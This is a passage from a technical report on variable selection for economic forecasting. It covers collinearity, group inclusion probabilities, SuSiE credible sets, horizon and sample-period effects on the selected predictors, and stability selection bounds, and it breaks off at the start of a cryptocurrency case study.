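*Bayesian Variable Selection in Multivariate Regression Under Collinearity in the Design Matrix* (Ghosh and Li, 2025) compares five Bayesian methods for predicting several outcomes at once. Four estimate the coefficients jointly with the correlations among the outcomes' errors. The fifth fits a separate spike-and-slab regression to each outcome and estimates the error correlations afterwards.

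Their simulations had 10 predictors and 4 outcomes. Neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.7, and the errors of different outcomes had a correlation of 0.9. Only two predictors mattered, with coefficients of 1.25 and −1 for every outcome. In one dataset of 40 observations, the joint spike-and-slab model gave estimates near zero (at most 0.013 in absolute value) for all eight of these coefficients. The separate regressions gave estimates of 0.85 to 1.03 for the first predictor and −0.92 to −1.02 for the second. With 200 observations, the joint model also came close to the true values.

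All four joint methods had this problem to some extent across 25 simulated datasets of 40 observations each. A horseshoe model with a fixed global scale and one local scale per predictor, shared across all outcomes, was the least affected. Another horseshoe model, with estimated global scales and a separate local scale for every coefficient, did not improve even when the sample doubled to 80.

Ghosh and Li then predicted the composition of biscuit dough from 50 measurements of reflected infrared light. Every pair of measurements had a correlation of at least 0.99. The table gives the typical size, in percentage points, of the prediction errors (root mean squared error) on dough samples not used in the fit.

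| Method | Fat | Sucrose | Flour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate spike-and-slab regressions | 1.53 | 2.37 | 1.48 |
| Joint spike-and-slab | 1.53 | 2.66 | 1.75 |
| Joint spike-and-slab with Laplace distributions (posterior mode) | 1.53 | 3.88 | 2.36 |
| Joint horseshoe, fixed global scale | 1.49 | 2.02 | 1.27 |
| Joint horseshoe, estimated global scales | 1.54 | 3.60 | 2.41 |

The horseshoe with the fixed global scale again performed best. The other methods' errors show that infrared light contains information about sugar, but the Laplace version set every coefficient for sucrose to zero, so a reader of its list would conclude that there is none.

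These results don't establish that fixing the global scale solves the problem, because the two horseshoe models also differ in their local scales, and in the better one the prior depends on the error correlations. Ghosh and Li say they cannot pinpoint why that model succeeds, and they suspect that its unusually large coefficients on the dough data may be inflated. They measured errors in coefficients and predictions, not how often each method retained the right predictors. The result for the separate regressions is the most relevant to someone forecasting a single outcome such as GDP growth, since there are no other outcomes whose errors could cause the problem. Someone using a VAR has reason to refit each equation separately and compare the results.

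The choice of summary also made a large difference in the study. When Ghosh and Li replaced posterior means with posterior medians, all five methods shrank most coefficients on the dough data to zero and predicted much worse. The split example shows why, since a predictor with an inclusion probability of 22% has a coefficient of zero in 78% of posterior draws, which makes its median exactly zero even though its mean still contains its share of the effect.

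*Variable Selection Using Shrinkage Priors* (2015) reports that a horseshoe model selects predictors better under high collinearity when combined with a two-step rule. The rule first sorts coefficients into large and small ones to estimate the number of real signals, then uses posterior medians to identify them. The dough results suggest caution with this rule when correlations approach 0.99, because the medians may no longer separate useful predictors from the rest.

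### Inclusion probabilities for groups

Ghosh and Ghattas recommend that researchers routinely examine the correlation matrix and calculate joint inclusion probabilities for correlated predictors. Joint probabilities cannot be worked out from the separate ones alone. If two predictors each have an inclusion probability of 50%, the probability that at least one belongs in the model is 100% if exactly one always enters, 75% if they enter independently, and 50% if they only enter together. This probability is easy to calculate from the posterior draws of a spike-and-slab model, because it is the share of draws in which at least one member of the group has a non-zero coefficient.

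The probability that both predictors belong helps show whether they are substitutes or are more useful together. In the example with five interchangeable predictors, any given pair appears together in only about 1% of draws, because one is usually enough. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a measure that divides the probability of including both by the probability of including exactly one. For two of the five, the ratio is 0.03, which indicates that they are substitutes. The long and short interest rates in the spread example would have a high ratio, since each is useful mainly when the other is in the model.

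A group's posterior probability should be compared with its prior probability. If each predictor has a prior inclusion probability of 0.23, a group of ten has a 93% prior probability of containing at least one included predictor, so a posterior probability of 95% would be very little evidence that any of them belongs. The last column of the earlier table shows the same effect. When the evidence is weak, the probability that at least one predictor belongs rises from 21% to 59% when one predictor becomes five copies, although the copies add no information.

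A researcher can correct for this by setting the prior for the group instead of for each predictor. To keep the group of five at a prior probability of 5%, the researcher gives each member a prior inclusion probability of about 1.02%. With weak evidence, the group's posterior probability is then 21%, the same as for a single predictor. With strong evidence, the group's posterior probability is 98%, but each member's is only 20%, slightly lower than before. The correction therefore makes the group probability meaningful, but the 0.5 cutoff is still just as misleading for individual predictors.

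Estimating q from the data partly helps. With q fixed at 0.5, the prior probability that at least one of five copies of a predictor enters the model is 97%, compared with 50% for a single predictor. A uniform prior on q lowers the figure for five copies to 83%. Barbieri and colleagues also find that putting a prior on q works far better than fixing it when predictors are redundant.

Other priors use the correlations directly. *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional linear models using an empirical correlation-adaptive prior* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses the data to determine whether the coefficients of correlated predictors should shrink towards each other or stay apart. Shrinking them together suits two surveys of the same thing, but it would hide the effect of the spread between two interest rates, which appears as coefficients with opposite signs.

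A simpler option is to include or exclude the whole group, as the group LASSO does. This avoids the split, but the researcher has to define the groups in advance, and a retained group may contain predictors that contribute nothing. The groups should be based on the correlation matrix or on what the series measure. If the researcher tries many groupings and reports the one with the highest probability, that probability does not account for the selection.

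### Credible sets of interchangeable predictors

Wang and colleagues developed a method that finds the groups during the analysis. They call it SuSiE, for "sum of single effects", and designed it for genetics, where researchers look for the DNA variants that affect a trait among many that are almost perfectly correlated. The model represents all the coefficients as a sum of up to L effects, each belonging to exactly one predictor. It estimates them as follows:

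1. Relate the outcome to each predictor separately, and convert the results into probabilities, adding up to 1, that each predictor is the source of the first effect.
2. Subtract the expected contribution of that effect from the outcome, and repeat the calculation on the remainder for the next effect.
3. Go through the effects again, re-estimating each one given the others, until the results settle.
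4. For each effect, rank the predictors by probability and add them to a set, starting from the top, until the total reaches 95%.

A credible set is a group of predictors that has at least a 95% probability of containing one with a non-zero coefficient. If five predictors are interchangeable, each has a probability of about 20%, and the set needs all five because four would reach only 80%. If the probabilities were 70%, 20%, 6%, 3% and 1%, the set would contain only the first three, which total 96%. Wang and colleagues discard any set in which two members have an absolute correlation below 0.5, because such a set usually arises when the method has found no further effect and has spread the probability over unrelated predictors.

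One simulation used to test SuSiE had 1,000 genetic variants, two of which had real effects. The variant most strongly associated with the outcome had no real effect but correlated with both that did. SuSiE included it in a set at first and removed it as the estimates settled. The final two sets each contained a variant with a real effect. One set had 3 members and the other had 37, all with small individual probabilities, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected them.

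Another test of SuSiE used thousands of datasets that combined real genetic data from 574 people with simulated outcomes. When only one variant affected the outcome, 98% of the credible sets contained such a variant, and the sets included 99% of all such variants. When five variants affected the outcome, 90% of the sets still contained at least one of them, but the sets included only 37% of them overall. A predictor may therefore matter even if no credible set includes it.

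The sets were also small. With five effects, the median set had 7 members, compared with 54 for a method that tests groups from a fixed hierarchy. For example, if the hierarchy pairs predictors 2 and 3, that method can't report "1 or 2" and has to report all three.

SuSiE has limits that matter for economic forecasting. Griffin (2024), in *Expressing and visualizing model uncertainty in Bayesian variable selection*, points out that it treats correlated predictors only as substitutes, so it does not suit predictors that are useful only together. In the spread example, each interest rate has a covariance of only 0.08 with growth, about one standard error in 200 observations. A method that starts by relating growth to one rate at a time could easily miss both. Wang and colleagues show a similar failure with two effects that cancel out. SuSiE missed both from its usual starting point but found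 them when started from the right answer.

The user also has to choose L. Setting it too high did little harm in Wang and colleagues' simulations, but *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* reports overlapping or correlated credible sets in real protein data. It describes trying values of L from 2 to 10 and using the highest that gave sets without such correlations. SuSiE also assumes few effects, and Wang and colleagues report trouble fitting it when 200 of 1,000 predictors mattered. Given the doubts about sparsity in economic data, a forecaster should not expect the success rates from genetics to carry over.

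Griffin's alternative starts from an ordinary spike-and-slab posterior. It divides the predictors into blocks and lists the plausible combinations within each block, which can include predictors that enter together. In an example with 180 simulated observations and 15 predictors, the most probable model had a probability of only 8.5%, and it took at least 15 models to reach a total probability of 50%. Griffin simplifies this to a few statements: predictors 9 and 10 are included, 7 and 8 are excluded, one predictor is included from each of the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, and the last five enter in one of three combinations.

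In the same example, the simulated outcome depended on predictors 7 and 8 but not on 9 and 10. All four were strongly collinear, and every model in the 50% set contained 9 and 10. Griffin's summary accurately describes that half of the posterior, but a reader would be wrong to infer from "include 9 and 10" that the outcome depends on them.

### How to report "at least one of these five"

Suppose the five interchangeable predictors are business surveys and the evidence is strong, as in the earlier table. A researcher who used a spike-and-slab prior with a prior inclusion probability of 0.05 could report:

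| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Prior probability that the model includes at least one survey | 22.6% |
| Posterior probability that it includes at least one | 99.7% |
| Inclusion probability of each survey | 22% |
| Probability that it includes any given pair | 1% |
| Expected number of surveys included | 1.1 |

The accompanying text could read: "At least one of these five surveys almost certainly belongs in the model, but the data do not show which." The expected number of 1.1 reflects both a prior under which extra predictors are unlikely and data that cannot show whether one survey is informative or all five are, so it does not mean that only one is informative.

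With a horseshoe model, the researcher can instead report the sum of the group's coefficients with its credible interval, provided that the surveys are standardised and positively correlated. For the two near-duplicates, the sum would be about 0.5 with a narrow interval, while the separate coefficients would have very wide intervals. When some coefficients in the group have opposite signs, as with the two interest rates, the sum can be near zero even though the group matters. The researcher should then report how much of the forecast's variance comes from the whole group.

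Some uses require choosing one predictor from a correlated group. *Variant selection to maximize variance explained in cis-Mendelian randomization*, a genetic study that uses SuSiE, takes the variant with the highest inclusion probability from each credible set. A forecaster can do the same and lose little accuracy, or choose the survey that is published first or costs least. The report should still name the other four surveys, because all five may be proxies for something that none of them measures directly.

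## How the list changes with forecast horizon and sample period

A business survey might help forecast next month's growth but be useless for forecasting growth a year ahead. Direct forecasting uses a separate regression for each horizon, so each horizon has its own coefficients and list of retained predictors. The lists can differ even when the system that generates the data never changes.

### One system, several lists

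Suppose that next month's outcome is

yₜ₊₁ = 0.6aₜ + 0.3bₜ + εₜ₊₁

where a and b are independent predictors with unit variance and the noise ε has variance 1. The two predictors differ in persistence. The best forecast of next month's a is 0.3 times its current value, while for b it is 0.95 times.

To forecast two months ahead, the forecaster needs next month's a and b but knows only this month's. The coefficient on a therefore falls to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the coefficient on b to 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. Each further month multiplies them by 0.3 and 0.95 again.

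| Horizon in months | Coefficient on a | Coefficient on b | Variance of the forecast error | Retained with a cutoff of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 | a and b |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.285 | 1.34 | b |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.257 | 1.38 | b |
| 12 | about 0 | 0.17 | 1.42 | neither |

Predictor a has twice the effect of predictor b on next month's outcome, but it leaves the list first as the forecast horizon lengthens. It is already absent at four months, while b falls below the cutoff at nine. A researcher who saw only the four-month list might conclude that a is irrelevant.

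A predictor can also appear only at longer horizons. Suppose that next month's b is 0.95 times this month's b plus 0.3 times a third variable, c, plus a little noise, and that c has unit variance and no persistence. One month ahead, c has a coefficient of exactly zero because it has not yet affected b. Two months ahead, its coefficient is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With a lower cutoff of 0.05, the list would contain a and b at one month, all three at two months, and b and c at four to twelve months. A reader could not tell from the one-month list whether c affects the outcome later.

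Some researchers use "twelve months ahead" to mean the outcome in the twelfth month, and others use it to mean the average over all twelve. In the original system, the coefficient on b is 0.17 for the twelfth month and 0.23 for the average, so a cutoff of 0.2 drops b for the twelfth month but keeps it for the average. The two predictors together explain about 2% of the variance of the twelfth month's outcome but 28% of the variance of the average, because averaging removes much of the monthly noise.

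### Noise and overlapping forecast periods

A predictor could drop off the list at a longer horizon even if its coefficient stayed the same size. The forecast error includes everything unexpected that happens between the forecast and the outcome, so its variance usually grows with the horizon. According to the formula in Kohns and Szendrei's *Horseshoe Prior Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2021), more noise and fewer observations both raise the horseshoe's shrinkage factor κ, so the same prior shrinks the estimate more.

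In the example, a forecaster with 200 months of data has 199 pairs of predictors and outcomes at a one-month horizon and 188 at a twelve-month horizon. The forecaster uses a spike-and-slab prior with a 10% inclusion probability and a slab standard deviation of 0.3. A coefficient estimate of 0.17 has a posterior inclusion probability of about 28% with the noise and sample size of the one-month regression, and 15% with those of the twelve-month regression.

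Overlapping forecast periods also make the estimates look far too precise, because most regression models treat forecast errors as independent. The average outcome for January to December shares eleven months with the average for February to January, so their forecast errors are strongly correlated. Two hundred months of data contain only 16 twelve-month periods that don't overlap.

For the twelve-month average, the usual formula puts the coefficient on b about eight standard errors from zero. Allowing for the overlap reduces this to about 2.6. Both figures are large-sample approximations. With the usual formula, an irrelevant predictor as persistent as b would appear more than two standard errors from zero about half the time. At long horizons, noise shortens the list, but a model that ignores the overlap can add slow-moving predictors unrelated to the outcome. The researcher therefore has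 to allow for correlated errors when selecting the predictors, not just when reporting the final forecast.

### Lists for growth at risk

The lower-tail finding about interest rates and consumer sentiment at the start of this report applies only to forecasts one year ahead. Kohns and Szendrei found a different pattern for forecasts one quarter ahead.

| Part of the distribution | Groups that feature strongly, one quarter ahead | Groups that feature strongly, four quarters ahead |
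|---|---|---|
| Lower tail of GDP growth | National accounts | Interest rates, consumer sentiment |
| Upper tail of GDP growth | National accounts, employment, household balance sheets | Money and credit, balance sheets outside the household sector |

The national accounts group includes consumption, investment and government spending, which together with trade add up to GDP. Kohns and Szendrei combined the four series that their model included most often, and the result was highly correlated with GDP growth. The one-quarter list therefore mostly reflects recent growth, which plays a similar role to a in the example. Kohns and Szendrei suggest that interest rates and credit matter more at longer horizons because they affect the economy with a delay.

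They also fitted models of average growth, which tended to select groups that were important in the tails as well as in the middle. A list for average growth can therefore include a predictor that is useful mainly in recessions without showing that this is the case.

The number of retained predictors also changed with the horizon. The table gives the average number for three of the paper's models. For the horseshoe and the Bayesian LASSO, this is the number left after the selection step.

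| Model | Lower tail, 1 and 4 quarters | Middle, 1 and 4 quarters | Upper tail, 1 and 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-and-slab | 13.0 and 9.1 | 19.2 and 13.0 | 14.7 and 8.5 |
| Horseshoe | 9.0 and 7.5 | 9.6 and 7.3 | 8.2 and 7.1 |
| Bayesian LASSO | 1.5 and 1.4 | 3.1 and 2.7 | 1.1 and 1.1 |

The lists are shorter at four quarters for the first two models and hardly change for the LASSO. But the choice of model affects their length much more than the horizon does. In the lower tail, going from one quarter to four removes 1.5 predictors from the horseshoe's list, while replacing the horseshoe with the LASSO removes 7.5. Comparing horizons is informative only if the prior and the selection rule stay the same.

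Greater noise does not easily explain the shorter lists here, because the forecasts became more accurate at longer horizons. The horseshoe model's mean squared error fell from 0.533 at one quarter to 0.376 at four. Kohns and Szendrei again point to delayed effects, which would explain why older data are useful. But a forecaster looking one quarter ahead also has the older data, and could reuse the forecast made three quarters earlier. If the outcome is growth in a single quarter, as in their equation, the lower error at four quarters suggests that the one-quarter model leaves out useful information in past values of the predictors. Its list would then be a poor guide to everything that helps forecast the next quarter.

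A researcher can include past values as additional predictors, but the delays the model retains can depend on whether the outcome is transformed. In *Bayesian Models for Joint Selection of Features and Auto-Regressive Lags*, Manna and Ghosh (2025) modelled the daily depth of groundwater at a forest site in South Carolina using current weather data and values from up to four days earlier. Rainfall two and three days earlier had inclusion probabilities above 99%, while rainfall one day earlier had a probability of only 4%. When they log-transformed the depth, rainfall on each of the four previous days had a probability of 100%, so the apparent delay of two to three days disappeared.

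### Lists from different periods

Kohns and Szendrei refitted their models each time a new quarter of data arrived, so their results show how selection changed over time. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the horseshoe model often selected price series in the mid-to-late 1980s. Around the 2008 financial crisis, it increasingly selected employment series, interest rates and non-household balance sheets for the lower tail. They note that earlier research on average outcomes, including Koop and Korobilis (2012), also found that the importance of predictors varies over time.

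These changes can occur without any change in the economy. By the end of 2007, the sample contained 152 quarters, of which about eight would lie below the 5th percentile. If a crisis adds four more such quarters, the evidence about the lower tail grows by half, and predictors that predicted this one crisis can enter the list. Kohns and Szendrei similarly note that quantile models can be sensitive to changes in a predictor's importance even when the coefficients are fixed.

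The LASSO and spike-and-slab results are harder to interpret as economic change. Predictors rarely kept a high inclusion probability for more than a quarter, even though consecutive samples shared more than 99% of their observations by the later years. One new quarter can hardly reverse the evidence from 150 others, so most of this turnover probably came from unstable selection. The horseshoe's selections changed more smoothly, which makes them easier to believe, but a model can retain the wrong predictor for years.

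Comparing a long sample with a recent one raises further problems. Manna and Ghosh used a spike-and-slab prior to relate daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to returns on individual shares. They fitted the model to data since 2007 and again to data since 2021.

| Company | Inclusion probability, data since 2007 | Inclusion probability, data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100% | 100% |
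| PepsiCo | 100% | 25% |
| AT&T | 100% | 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | 19% | 97% |
| Nvidia | 8% | 100% |
| McDonald's | 2% | 83% |

Manna and Ghosh interpret the differences as changes in the market, such as the growing importance of technology companies. This is plausible for Nvidia, because the S&P 500 weights companies by market value and Nvidia's value rose enormously over the period. It doesn't obviously fit McDonald's. The fall for PepsiCo could also be due to sample size, since the shorter sample has far fewer trading days and so provides weaker evidence about companies with small weights.

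In this case, a researcher could check the interpretation against the index's published weights. The model included share returns from the same day, and Manna and Ghosh found no important role for earlier returns. The retained shares therefore mainly describe what the index contains rather than forecast its movement the next day.

### Models in which predictors enter and leave

A researcher can fit one model whose coefficients change over time instead of fitting separate models to separate periods. In *Dynamic Variable Selection with Spike-and-Slab Process Priors*, Rockova and McAlinn (2017) give each predictor a coefficient for every month. Each coefficient comes either from a spike around zero or from a slab centred close to the previous month's value. The probability of the slab depends on that previous value. With one of the settings they tried, it is 61% after a coefficient of 0 and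 90% after a coefficient of 2. A predictor that mattered last month is therefore likely to matter this month, which makes predictors less likely to appear on the list only briefly.

The paper tests the method on 100 simulated periods with 50 predictors. One predictor always mattered, three mattered in some periods, and 46 never mattered. For comparison, the paper also refits a LASSO each period, as is common, and calls its selections "erratic" because nothing links one period's list to the next. The LASSO misclassified 20% of the coefficients as zero or non-zero.

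The dynamic model estimated the coefficients more accurately than the LASSO under all 24 combinations of settings. However, its selections were very sensitive to the settings, so linking the lists over time does not remove the need to vary the prior. The share of wrongly classified coefficients ranged from 6% to 84% and exceeded the LASSO's in seven of the 24 cases. In the 6% case, the model still misclassified 48% of the coefficients of the four predictors that mattered, and its overall rate was low because it set most of the other coefficients to zero.

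Rockova and McAlinn then forecast monthly US inflation one month ahead from 119 series, using data from 1986 to 2015. The model retained 19 series. Ten of these measure housing starts or building permits, nationally and in four regions, and two are nearly identical measures of hours worked, so the list contains far fewer than 19 separate findings. Some of the retained series may also be irrelevant. With the same settings, the model retained an average of about 6 irrelevant predictors at a time in the simulation with 50 candidates and about 21 in another with 1,000.

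The dynamic model's squared forecast error was about a twentieth of the LASSO's, but Rockova and McAlinn did not compare the dynamic model with a simple forecast such as last month's inflation.

Rockova and McAlinn found that the coefficient on the gap between riskier corporate bond yields and the Federal Reserve's main interest rate shrank to zero just before the 2008 crisis and returned during it. They suggest that policymakers might treat a similar pattern as a warning of a future crisis. But they estimated these coefficients at the end of 2015, using all the data. In a model that links each month to the next, data from the crisis affect the estimates for the months before it. To show that the warning would have been visible in 2007, they would need estimates that use only data available then. Even with those estimates, a single crisis would be weak evidence for a general pattern.

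Huber and colleagues separate two questions that a changing list combines, namely whether a predictor matters and whether its effect changes. They write each coefficient as

βⱼₜ = βⱼ₀ + √vⱼ × β̃ⱼₜ

where βⱼ₀ is the starting value and β̃ⱼₜ is a random walk, which adds an independent step with variance 1 each period. The size of √vⱼ determines how much the coefficient changes. Huber and colleagues apply SAVS to both βⱼ₀ and √vⱼ in every posterior draw. If both are zero, the predictor is out of the model. If only √vⱼ is zero, the predictor has a constant effect. A non-zero √vⱼ means that its effect changes over time.

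In simulations with 30 predictors and a horseshoe prior, when 90% of the parameters were truly zero, the method set more than 99% of those to zero. When only 30% were truly zero, it set about 77% of those to zero. These rates do not count the real changes the method missed, so a rule that set every parameter to zero would score 100%.

SAVS could miss substantial changes in a coefficient. With 400 observations and a unit-variance predictor, its cutoff for √vⱼ is typically around 0.023. A random walk with steps of that size has a standard deviation of 0.46 after 400 periods, so SAVS could report a constant effect for a coefficient that had drifted by almost half a unit.

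### Telling a real change from unstable selection

A predictor can leave the list because its estimated coefficient has moved slightly across a cutoff. Suppose the true coefficient is always 0.3, the cutoff is 0.2, and a researcher fits separate models to two 100-month periods with a standard error of 0.1 in each. Ignoring shrinkage, there is a 27% chance that one model retains the predictor and the other drops it. If the true coefficient is 0.2, the chance is 50%.

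The researcher should therefore estimate the difference between the coefficients, with its uncertainty, instead of comparing the lists. If the estimates are 0.22 and 0.18 and the standard error of their difference is 0.14, the difference of 0.04 is no evidence of change. Even a large difference may be due to chance if the researcher found it by searching through many predictors. Among 130 predictors with constant and independently estimated coefficients, we would expect one or two to show a difference of more than 2.5 standard errors.

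The list can also change because a predictor varies more in one period than in another. Suppose a one-point rise in an interest rate always goes with a change of 0.1 in the outcome. If the rate has a standard deviation of 3 points in the first period and 0.5 in the second, its standardised coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0.05. A cutoff of 0.2 then drops the rate from the second list, although the relationship per percentage point is the same. Using the same standard deviation to scale both coefficients makes them comparable, but the second period still contains little information about the effect of a large change in the rate.

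Simulation can show how much the list of retained predictors would differ between periods even if the true coefficients stayed constant. The researcher fits a model with constant coefficients to the whole sample, generates a few hundred artificial outcome series from it, splits each at the date of the suspected change, and selects predictors separately in each part. The artificial errors should have the same correlation over time as the real ones. If the artificial lists differ between periods as much as the real ones do, the real lists provide no evidence of a change. Resampling the data within one period is a related check on whether selection is stable.

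A claim of real change is more convincing if it holds when the chosen date is moved slightly and if the researcher had a reason to expect the change, such as a new monetary policy. When one predictor replaces a near-duplicate, the researcher should check whether the evidence for the group as a whole has changed.

### Comparing horizons and start dates

For monthly data, a practical comparison could use horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months and three or four start dates. The researcher should keep the candidate predictors, units and selection rule the same, and state whether the global scale stays fixed or adjusts to the noise at each horizon. Three details prevent misleading comparisons:

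1. Use the same outcome months for every horizon, so that a crisis does not enter some regressions and not others.
2. Move the start date by a few months as well as by several years. A list that changes after a small move is probably unstable.
3. Include some windows of equal length, because a longer sample can retain smaller coefficients.

The results belong in one table, with a row for each predictor or correlated group and a column for each combination of horizon and period. Each cell should give the coefficient, its uncertainty and the inclusion probability or selection share. Blank cells for dropped predictors would hide coefficients that only just missed the cutoff.

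| Pattern in the table | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Large coefficient at short horizons only, for every start date | The predictor's information fades quickly |
| Large coefficient at long horizons only, for every start date | The predictor's information concerns later outcomes, or the model has ignored overlapping errors |
| Retained only in samples that include one crisis | The evidence comes mainly from that crisis |
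| Retained and dropped as the start date moves by a few months | The coefficient is near the cutoff, or another predictor can replace it |
| Coefficient differs clearly between periods, whatever the exact dates | The relationship may have changed |

Any claim about a retained predictor should name the outcome, the horizon and the period. For example, Rockova and McAlinn's model, fitted to monthly US data from 1986 to 2015, retained two bond spreads for forecasting inflation one month ahead, with coefficients that varied over time. "Bond spreads drive inflation" is too broad a summary of that result.

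## Checking the list by resampling the data

Even with the prior, coding, horizon and period fixed, the list depends on which observations are in the sample. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, tested how much this matters using data on 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the American Housing Survey. They predicted the logarithm of each home's value from 150 variables and 12 indicators for missing answers. They chose a LASSO penalty, randomly divided the homes into ten parts of about 5,000, and fitted the LASSO to each part with that penalty.

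Each of the ten fits left out more than half of the variables, but the omitted variables differed between fits, with few stable patterns. Forecast accuracy hardly changed from one part of the data to another. Mullainathan and Spiess explain that correlated variables, such as number of rooms and floor area, can replace each other in a forecast.

The parts were random draws from one survey, so a change in the housing market cannot explain the differences. Each part had about 30 homes per variable, far more data than most economic forecasters have. A list from all 51,808 homes would be more stable than a list from a tenth of them, but a forecaster with only one of the ten parts would have had no sign that the other nine gave different lists.

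### Stability selection

Few forecasters can afford to divide their data into ten. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a method that repeatedly reuses half of the data:

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the LASSO, or any other selection method, to that half and record which predictors it retains.
3. Repeat this about 100 times. A predictor's selection frequency is the share of half-samples in which the method retained it.
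4. Keep the predictors whose selection frequency is at or above a cut, written π. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a cut between 0.6 and 0.9 and find that the results vary little within that range.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with 4,088 gene-expression measurements as predictors. They shuffled the measurements of all but six genes across the samples, which made the shuffled genes irrelevant. A LASSO with its penalty chosen by cross-validation retained 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

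### The bound on false selections

Stability selection also comes with a limit on the expected number of irrelevant predictors that pass the cut:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where p is the number of candidates and q is the average number of predictors retained per half-sample. (This q is a count, not the inclusion parameter of the spike-and-slab prior.) The researcher can set q directly by stopping the LASSO once q predictors have entered.

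To derive the bound, suppose p = 130, q = 10 and π = 0.8. If the method is no worse than guessing, it retains an irrelevant predictor in at most 10/130, or 7.7%, of half-samples. Two halves with no observations in common are independent, so both retain it in at most 0.6% of pairs on average. A predictor with a selection frequency of 80% must appear in both halves in at least 60% of pairs, because at least one half misses it in at most 40%. The probability that a share averaging at most 0.6% reaches 60% is at most 0.6/60, or about 1%. With up to 130 irrelevant predictors, the expected number of false selections is at most 1.3.

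| Predictors retained per half-sample, q | Bound, cut of 0.6 | Bound, cut of 0.8 | Bound, cut of 0.9 | Most predictors that can pass a cut of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 20 | 15.4 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 25 |
| 30 | 34.6 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 37 |

The last column follows because the selection frequencies add up to q. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) therefore advises choosing q large enough for all the relevant predictors to be selected.

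This makes a low bound hard to get when many predictors matter. For 30 of 130 predictors to pass a cut of 0.8, q must be at least 24, which makes the bound at least 7.4.

The bound also applies to the expected number of false selections, not their share of the list. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* points out that it can exceed one. If q is 10 and only three predictors pass, an expected 1.3 false selections could make up nearly half of the list.

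Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved the bound under three assumptions: the observations are independent, the method is no worse than random guessing, and the irrelevant predictors are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that swapping the irrelevant predictors' labels would not change their chances of selection, separately or together. This holds, for example, if they are all unrelated to everything else. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is "perhaps stronger than one would wish", but the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

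### Complementary pairs and correlated predictors

Economic predictors are rarely exchangeable. An irrelevant interest rate that closely follows a relevant one is much more likely to be selected than an irrelevant rainfall series. If nearly every half-sample retains the irrelevant interest rate, it alone adds about 1 to the expected number of false selections, even if the formula gives a lower total.

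Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, proved a bound that requires neither exchangeability nor a method better than guessing. They divide the data at random into two halves, fit the method to each, and repeat this 50 times, which gives 100 fits in complementary pairs. The bound holds even with a single pair, but it limits only how many predictors with a low chance of selection pass the cut. They usually define "low" as at or below the average, q/p. The irrelevant interest rate has a high chance of selection, so selecting it is not an error under this bound.

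They also tighten the bound by assuming that, for each rarely selected predictor, the share of pairs in which both halves retain it has a distribution with a single peak. With 130 candidates, 50 pairs and a cutoff of 0.8, the bound falls from 1.3 to about 0.6 at q = 10, and from 0.3 to about 0.16 at q = 5.

A further assumption about the shape of the distribution tightens the bound more, which helps because the original bound can be too strict to be useful. Shah and Samworth classified colon tissue as cancerous or normal from 1,908 genes, with q = 8 and at most 0.5 expected errors. With the original bound, the list had an average of 1.1 genes, and the resulting classifier was wrong for about 22% of new samples. With the tightest bound, the list averaged 5.1 genes, and the classifier was wrong for about 16%.

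Correlation can also keep relevant predictors off the list. If the LASSO retains a different one of five interchangeable surveys each time, each is selected about 20% of the time and none passes the cut. The Bolasso, a stricter variant described in *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), makes this worse because it keeps only the predictors that the LASSO selects in every sample drawn with replacement. In Shah and Samworth's simulations, their method found fewer of the relevant predictors when neighbouring predictors had correlations of 0.75 or more, though it still found a sizeable proportion at 0.9.

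Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest recording how often the method retains at least one member of a group. For the five surveys, that frequency would be close to 100%. The researcher should define the groups before looking at the frequencies and compare each group with a group of irrelevant predictors of the same size. If a method retains each of eight irrelevant predictors in 10% of half-samples, independently of the others, it retains at least one of the eight in 57% of them.

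### Resampling a time series

Random half-samples do not suit most forecasting data. If January is in one half and February in the other, the two halves contain much of the same information, so the model is likely to give similar results on both, even for an irrelevant predictor. Overlapping outcomes make the problem worse.

A researcher can reduce the problem by resampling blocks of consecutive observations:

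1. Match each month's predictors, including any past values, with the later outcome before resampling, so that no observation combines months from two separate blocks.
2. Divide these observations into blocks that are long enough to contain most of the dependence between neighbouring months.
3. If the outcome is an average over h months, leave out h − 1 observations between blocks, so that outcomes in different blocks do not overlap.
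4. Assign half of the blocks at random to one half-sample and the rest to the other, fit the method to each, and repeat.

For a twelve-month average, 200 months of data give 188 observations. These make six blocks of 22 with gaps of 11 between them. There are only ten ways to divide six blocks in half, so running 100 fits would repeat the same splits. At a one-month horizon no gaps are necessary, and there are 92,378 ways to divide twenty blocks of about ten months in half. Resampling is therefore least informative at long horizons. Both bounds also require independent observations, so they are only a rough guide when the data are resampled in blocks.

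Recording which blocks were in each half-sample can show whether a predictor's selection depends on a single block. If the evidence for a predictor comes from one crisis within a single block, the method will retain the predictor mainly in the half-samples that contain that block, so its selection frequency will be near 50%. A predictor with a moderate relationship in every period could have the same frequency without depending on any one block.

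### A worked case from cryptocurrency markets

In *HODL Strategy or Fantasy?*, Zhang and Watts (2025) used block resampling to choose predictors of returns from buying and holding cryptocurrency. They studied seven individual coins and a basket of 378, over holding periods of up to three years. The candidate predictors were weekly financial and economic series and the Fear & Greed Index, a measure of investor sentiment. They calculated each series' moving average and volatility over 4, 8, 12 and 24 weeks, which gave eight versions of each.

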